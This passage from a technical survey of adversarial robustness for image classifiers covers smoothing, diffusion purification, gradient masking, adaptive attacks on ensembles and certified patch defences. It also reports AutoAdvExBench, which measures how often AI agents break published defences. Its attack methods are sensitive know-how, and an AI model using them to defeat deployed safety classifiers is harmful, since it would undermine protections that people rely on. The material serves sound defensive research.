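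The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If the network labels 1,000 copies and they all come out as "cat", the defender can be 99.9% confident that pA is above 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23. To show with the same confidence that "owl" has a probability below 0.001, the defender needs about 6,900 copies, none of them labelled "owl". Classifying one picture therefore takes thousands of passes through the network. More noise increases the radius for the same probabilities, but it also hides the object and lowers pA.

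The guarantee also covers only small changes when they are spread over a large image. A perturbation of length 0.64, spread evenly, can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 levels, but each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture by only 0.4 of a level. Changing every value in the larger picture by one level gives a length of 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. A translucent overlay that typically changes each value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a length of about 39.

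Other certified defences use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which the proof succeeds. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, because a verifier can fail to find a proof and an attack can fail to find an error. Talluri mentions a test suite, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

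### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before classification. Purification with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures step by step, works in three stages:

1. The defender mixes the image with random noise: noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps.
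3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

If a is 0.9, a perturbation of 8 levels shrinks from 0.031 to 0.030, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about ten times as large. The diffusion model then restores detail according to what it learned from ordinary pictures, which probably doesn't include the attacker's pattern. Some of the perturbation survives if there is too little noise, and the model may restore a different object if there is too much.

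Purification is hard to test because an attacker has to compute the gradient through every denoising step, and each run uses different noise. Talluri reports that early tests relied on flawed gradients and too few random runs. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both in 2025, the measured robustness fell sharply. A separate study, DiffHammer, confirmed the drop for several purification methods.

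The number of runs matters because a single run can make a vulnerable image look safe. Suppose purification restores the correct label for an attacked image in 80% of runs. A test with one run will usually count the image as robust, yet an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one error. A majority vote over many runs would prevent errors in this example, but Kassis and colleagues also defeated versions with a majority vote, so for many images the correct label must have stopped being the most common result. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs per image.

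Purification and smoothing both add noise, but only smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. The high robustness first reported for purification was mostly due to weak tests.

### When gradients hide the weakness

Purification is one example of gradient masking, in which the gradients available to an attacker don't point toward nearby images that would cause an error. The errors still exist, but the usual attacks can't find them. *REGroup* (2020) distinguishes three forms:

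- **Vanishing gradients** are too small to be useful, for example because the logits are very large.
- **Shattered gradients** are missing or meaningless, for example because a step in the defence rounds the pixel values.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence is random.

According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on gradient masking. Masking can also occur without an obvious cause. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary convolutional network in front of it. Every part of the system had a gradient. Its accuracy under attack was 90.8%, but its true robust accuracy was below 20%. Talluri cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can also mask gradients at certain batch sizes and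 learning rates.

The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a well-known checklist from 2019, which calls for adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack meets the last two requirements fairly well but isn't tailored to a particular defence. Shortened tests are weaker still. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, used a quarter of the CIFAR test images to save computation, and acknowledges that its settings cause the attack to miss some borderline images.

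### The multi-resolution ensemble

A defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan shows why these requirements matter. Their paper, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), reported high robustness without adversarial training. The defence has three parts:

1. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds random noise, enlarges the copies again and adds more noise. The network processes all the copies together.
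2. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network each produce their own logits. An attack that fools the last layer may leave the earlier layers largely unaffected.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the logits so that no single layer can dominate.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then takes each class's highest resulting score across the layers and subtracts it from all of that class's scores. Finally, it sorts each class's scores and uses one near the middle (the third highest in the released code). In the table's three-layer example, an attacker has fooled the last layer, and CrossMax uses the second-highest score.

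| | Cat | Fox | Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, logits | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2, logits | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 3, logits | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Plain average | 3.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The plain average gives "owl", while CrossMax gives "cat". But CrossMax also makes the gradient much less useful, because each final score depends on only a few of the logits, and which ones can change abruptly as the image changes.

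Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a further reason to trust the defence. When they started from a plain grey image and pushed it toward a target class, the result contained recognisable features of that class. Adversarially trained networks often behave the same way.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough. They plotted the loss around an image and found many sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they fixed the random choices. They also tested the attack after retraining the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial version nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of images, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence that the defence worked.

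They then built a stronger attack in stages. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed the perturbation on that easier model and applied it to the full defence. They also averaged the gradient over many random runs, using expectation over transformation, the technique that makes printed patterns robust. The table gives the defence's accuracy on 100 images from each dataset at a budget of 8/255.

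| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Margin loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two adaptive attacks for each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

No step required a new idea, and most of the decline came from knowing which part of the defence to remove. With only 100 images, the 11% result is compatible with a true value of about 6% to 19%, still far below 62%. The attack was untargeted, so these figures don't show how often it could produce a chosen class.

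The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that its perturbations reached 160 levels, 20 times the limit. The attack ran in stages, and each stage applied the limit to changes from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the table gives the corrected figures. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program used only for that purpose.

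Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" under attacks that respect the limit. This is true, since an undefended network would usually score close to zero, but adversarial training provides much more robustness. He also argues that successful attacks on the defence often change what a person sees, for example by making a cat look more like a dog. Zhang and colleagues saw this in only some of their images, so recognisable perturbations are poor evidence that a defence works.

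Fort and Lakshminarayanan got their best results from larger models that also used adversarial training, but they didn't release those models. Zhang and colleagues tested only the version without adversarial training, so it remains unclear how much the ensemble adds to an adversarially trained network.

### Recovering the original label

Other defences try to recover the original label after an attack has succeeded. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, does this by attacking the adversarial image again. The method recovered the original label for more than 90% of images under each of seven untargeted attacks on three datasets.

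Targeted attacks were harder to undo. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures whose original label the method recovered, grouped by the target class's rank on the unaltered picture. The defender used the one-step method for the second attack.

| First attack | Second class | Third class | Fourth class | Fifth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated signed steps | 99.7% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 89.1% |
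| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 97.2% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| HopSkipJump, which uses only labels | 72.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 51.7% |
| One step | 91.7% | 39.0% | 25.1% | 15.6% |

The second attack lowers the score of the current label without information about the original class. If the target is the runner-up, the original class is usually just across the nearest boundary. With a lower-ranked target, a third class may lie in between, or the gradient may point toward another class even though the original one is also close. An image labelled "owl" may then become "fox" instead of returning to "cat".

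The size of the first perturbation also matters. For one-step attacks, its average Euclidean length rose from 2.4 for the second class to 23.6 for the fifth, which left many images far from their original class. For attacks with repeated steps, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.33.

The method needs a detector, because attacking an unaltered image would turn a correct label into a wrong one. In tests with one detector on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 86.5% to 88.6%, depending on the detector's settings.

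These results probably overstate how well the defence works against both kinds of attack, because none of the attackers knew about it. An attacker who did could use a large κ in Carlini and Wagner's method to move the image further into the target class. They could also simulate the second attack and keep only images for which it leads to another wrong label. The tests also stopped at the fifth class, and success was already falling with rank.

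### AI agents that test defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work, so researchers have begun to measure whether AI agents can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from published defences. An agent receives the paper and code for a defence and must produce images that defeat it. A program can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images.

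*AutoAdvExBench* narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 with varied defences and public code. The researchers could run the code from only 46 of them, which gave 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a teaching course. The table gives the share of these defences that agents broke, as reported in the later conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

| Agent | Teaching exercises | Published research code |
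|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models performed almost equally on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many of the real defences. Performance on tidy exercises is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent handles research code.

Breaking a defence automatically doesn't always refute the original paper, because the benchmark may use a simplified version of the defence or unsuitable settings. The models might also have seen published attacks on some of the defences during training. That probably didn't help much, since giving agents in the first version the relevant attack paper didn't significantly raise their success rate.

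No newer results for image defences seem to have been published. The figures come from models released by mid-2025. Agents have improved greatly since then, so current agents can probably break a larger share of the defences.

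## How well do defences stop adversarial patches?

Adversarial training and randomized smoothing protect against changes that are small at each pixel or small in total, but a patch makes changes that are large by both measures. A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers only 2% of a 224-by-224 image, but the attacker can change each of its 3,072 values by any amount. Changing them all by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale gives a Euclidean length of about 28, far outside the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. Raising the budget to cover such changes doesn't help, because an attacker who could change every pixel that much could replace the whole picture.

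Patch defences rely on the 98% of the image outside the patch being unaltered. If the defender could cover the patch, an ordinary classifier would usually still recognise the object, but the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) describes a defence that works with any classifier and needs only an upper limit on the size of the patch. The defender prepares a grid of square masks that overlap enough for any patch within that limit to fit entirely inside at least one. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch and a 6-by-6 grid, s is 33 and the masks are 64 pixels wide.

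The defence then works as follows:

1. It covers the image with each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks at every mask that gave a label other than the most common one. It keeps that mask in place and adds each mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask predictions match the first mask's label, the defence returns that label.
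4. If no mask passes this test, the defence returns the most common label from the first round.

A mask that covers the patch leaves a clean image, and adding a second mask seldom changes that image's label. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label will usually change.

Suppose there are only four masks, one for each corner, and the picture shows a cat. The attacker puts a patch meant to make the classifier predict "owl" in the top left corner, which mask A covers. When mask C is applied, the classifier happens to predict "fox" instead.

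| First mask | Label with this mask alone | With A added | With B added | With C added | With D added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | Passes |
| B | owl | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | Most common label |
| C | fox | cat | fox | fox | fox | Fails |
| D | owl | not needed | not needed | not needed | not needed | Most common label |

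A simple vote would give "owl", the target class, but PatchCleanser returns "cat".

To certify an image, the defender starts with a clean picture whose correct label is known and tries every single mask and every pair. That is 10 combinations for four masks and 666 for 36. If the classifier is right every time, no patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong label. The proof considers the mask M that covers the patch:

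- M alone gives the correct label, so the first round can't agree on a wrong one.
- A mask with a wrong label fails the second round, because adding M restores the correct label.
- If the most common label is wrong, M goes to the second round and passes, so the defence never reaches step 4.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker computes the patch, so it also covers attackers who know the defence.

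If masks A and D together hide so much of the cat that the classifier predicts "fox", the image is not certified. The attack in the example would then succeed, because mask A would fail the second round and the defence would return "owl". Other uncertified images may still be safe, since the attacker also has to find a patch that works under the remaining masks.

### Accuracy by patch size

The table gives results for PatchCleanser with a vision transformer and 36 masks. Without the defence, the transformer was 84.8% accurate on ImageNet and 99.0% on CIFAR-10.

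| Images | Share covered by the patch | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| ImageNet | 8% | above 80% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet | 25% | above 80% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 99.0% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

Certified accuracy, like robust accuracy, puts an upper limit on how often a targeted attack can succeed. With a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, an attacker can get a chosen wrong class on at most 37.9% of images, including the 16.1% that were already misclassified without a patch.

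The defence lowers ordinary accuracy only slightly, but certified accuracy is much lower because the classifier must be right under every pair of masks. Training on partly covered pictures helps. *PatchCleanser* used a simple form of this, and *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved on it, reaching 64.9% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. This still seems to be about the best result with a complete proof.

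Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report 75.5% certified accuracy for the same patch size. Their method uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly six cover any patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the method returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Their theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the correct label. For example, all six masks that cover a patch on a picture of a cat might give "cat", and so might one mask that misses the patch. "Cat" would then appear seven times, so the method would return the most common label, which could be "owl". Without a proof that excludes such cases, the 75.5% shouldn't count as certified accuracy.

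The single round is also meant to save computation, but the published formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting, more than the 666 combinations that PatchCleanser checks.

### When a mask hides the evidence

Certified accuracy on ImageNet can be a poor guide to other tasks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 reached 4.8% certified accuracy and a smaller network reached 1.7%. A single PatchCleanser mask can hide the digits that distinguish a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h one, and PatchCleanser could not certify the smaller network on any of the 651 speed-limit signs.

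They then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.5% for the smaller network. The defended ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Some of the remaining signs may be impossible to certify, because training can't help if two masks hide everything that distinguishes one sign from another.

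The improvement is large enough to be convincing, although the researchers trained each network only once and tested 2,000 images. The new training also helped against actual patches. PatchCleanser with the normally trained ResNet-50 was 74.6% accurate against them, slightly below the 76.6% of the same network with no defence. With the new training, the defended network was 85.7% accurate. Those patches targeted the undefended network, so a better attack could lower this figure, but not below the certified 60.0%.

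### Limiting what each prediction sees

The other certified approach leaves the patch in the picture but limits how many partial predictions it can affect. In an ordinary network, a patch in one corner can influence every feature. *PatchGuard* (2020) uses networks in which each feature depends only on a small region of the image, called its receptive field. If these regions are r pixels wide and start s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most this many features in each direction:

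(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

If regions are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch affects at most 6 in each direction, or 36 of the 676 regions in a 224-by-224 image.

In the simplest version, each region votes for a class. A patch can move at most 36 votes from "cat" to "owl", which narrows the gap between them by at most 72. If "cat" leads by 400 votes to 150, the patch can't make "owl" win. The defender can also work out from the votes how large a patch the prediction would withstand, whereas masking defences usually need the patch size in advance, as *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out. The drawback of voting is that a small region often doesn't show enough of the object to identify it.

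*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. The first part of its network processes small regions of the image and runs only once. PatchCleanser's masks then cover the resulting features instead of the pixels, so only the rest of the network runs many times. The table compares defences on ImageNet against one square patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser scores slightly lower here than in its original paper because these networks had no extra training data.

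| Defence | Approach | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust | Masks on the image | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest | Masks on the image | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCURE, fastest | Small regions, then masks | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| ECViT | Votes from parts of the image | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.25 |
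| PatchGuard | Small regions | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| De-randomized smoothing | Votes from parts of the image | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |

Masking gives the highest certified accuracy, but PatchCleanser's most robust version is about 90 times slower than an undefended network. PatchCURE's fastest version removes almost all of this delay but loses 17 points of certified accuracy. Voting can also be slow, because some versions run a whole classifier on each part of the image.

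Newer voting defences have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared one of these defences with a more robust version of PatchCURE, using the same patch size. The voting defence reached 71.4% accuracy without an attack and 41.2% certified accuracy, while PatchCURE reached 81.4% and 53.4%.

A defence that only has to warn of an attack can certify more images. Minority Reports, which raises an alarm when masked predictions disagree, certified 74.3% of images in *PatchCleanser*'s tests. But an attacker can trigger alarms at will, which is a serious problem for a system with no person to take over.

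### Finding, erasing and repainting the patch

Defences without a proof of robustness are usually designed to locate and remove the patch. Digital watermarking, an early example, covers areas where many pixels strongly affect the prediction. Local gradients smoothing weakens abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which are common in patches. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple attacks with full access to the model easily broke most such defences.

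The first certified patch defence calculates the range of outputs that any patch could produce. It needs too much computation for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, it reached 30.8% certified accuracy, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

Later defences use trained networks to find the patch. SAC cuts it out, while DIFFender and Diff-PAD use diffusion models to repaint the affected area. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defences against attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks easily bypassed SAC. PAD, which looks for general properties of patches, remained relatively robust. DIFFender was harder to defeat than NutNet, another defence based on a generative model.

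The study attributes DIFFender's advantage to the randomness of its diffusion model, which makes an adaptive attack harder to compute. Such randomness is weak evidence of security, because it also made diffusion purification look robust against noise until researchers tested it properly. The results also come from tests on object detectors, so classifiers may behave differently.

Less visible patches pose a different problem for these defences, because there may be nothing conspicuous to detect. Dutta and Zhang report high success rates for patches that start as copies of the pixels underneath, against all six defences they tested, including SAC, DIFFender and Diff-PAD. The toaster patch of Brown and colleagues succeeded on 0% to 46.8% of images, depending on the defence. Dutta and Zhang computed their patches on the classifier without adapting them to each defence, so these tests may understate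 how vulnerable the defences are. Visibility does not affect PatchCleanser's certificate, because a large enough mask covers a faint patch as completely as a bright one.

Training on covered images can improve a certified defence, but it is unreliable on its own. In the traffic-sign study, each network was also tested without a masking defence on patches computed directly against it. Training on covered signs raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 80.7% but lowered the smaller network's from 76.1% to 70.0%. A defender can also use adversarial training with patches instead of noise, but this takes much more computation and provides no certificate.

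### What a certificate assumes

PatchCleanser's main results assume one square patch of limited size, anywhere in the image. If the patch is larger than the limit the defender chose, the guarantee no longer applies. A higher limit is safer and hardly affects accuracy on unaltered images, but it requires larger masks, which lower certified accuracy.

The defender can allow for other shapes and more patches by adding masks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested this on 500 ImageNet images.

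| What the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square covering 1% | 68.2% |
| One rectangle of any shape covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares covering 1% each | 45.8% |

Two small patches are harder to certify against than one patch with the same total area. The defence has to cover both at once, so the classifier must be right under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that is 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for a single patch. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence they tested could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

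The certificate also assumes that the attacker changes nothing outside the patch, so it doesn't cover a patch combined with adversarial noise over the rest of the image.

Another limitation is that PatchCleanser certifies only clean images with known labels. A certified accuracy of 62.1% estimates how the defence will perform on similar pictures, but it can't be used to check whether the label of a particular new picture is correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that comparing the masked predictions with the classifier's label for the new picture can't confirm the label of a certified image once a patch has fooled the classifier. For example, if the classifier predicts "owl" for the unmasked picture but "cat" when a mask covers the patch, the check fails even when PatchCleanser correctly returns "cat".

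MRCert uses up to four masks at once and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. Among ImageNet pictures whose patches had fooled the undefended classifier, it certified the correct label for 35.1% with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE certified none of them. However, MRCert has lower certified accuracy on clean images, at 39.5% compared with PatchCURE's 53.4% for 32-pixel patches. It also assumes that each picture contains at most one patch.

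### Patterns spread over several regions

*DorPatch*, presented by He, Ma and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2024, describes an attack that violates the assumption of a single patch by spreading a pattern over several separate regions. The pattern could make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, both in image files and in physical tests. Some of these wrong predictions passed the agreement test under every pair of masks, so a user who treated agreement as a certificate would trust them.

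This doesn't contradict PatchCleanser's proof, which relies on some mask removing the whole of a single patch. When that holds and the predictions on all the masked images agree, the label doesn't depend on the patch. Part of a spread-out pattern may remain in every masked image, so agreement no longer guarantees anything. *PatchCleanser* also states that its certificates apply to labelled test images, not to individual pictures in use. The finding is still a serious practical objection, because a real attacker isn't limited to a single patch.

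Separate stickers don't always defeat PatchCleanser. The sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues failed against it in the same study. The patterns made by He and colleagues take longer to prepare than a single patch, as the team acknowledges, and they work less well on other models. In one test, an untargeted pattern computed on one network caused errors on another for 45.3% of images.

He and colleagues suggest keeping the model's weights private and training on such patterns, though they expect the training to require a lot of computation. PatchCleanser's developers don't seem to have published a reply. Their extension to several patches could in principle cover separate regions, but the number of mask combinations grows very quickly with the number of patches.
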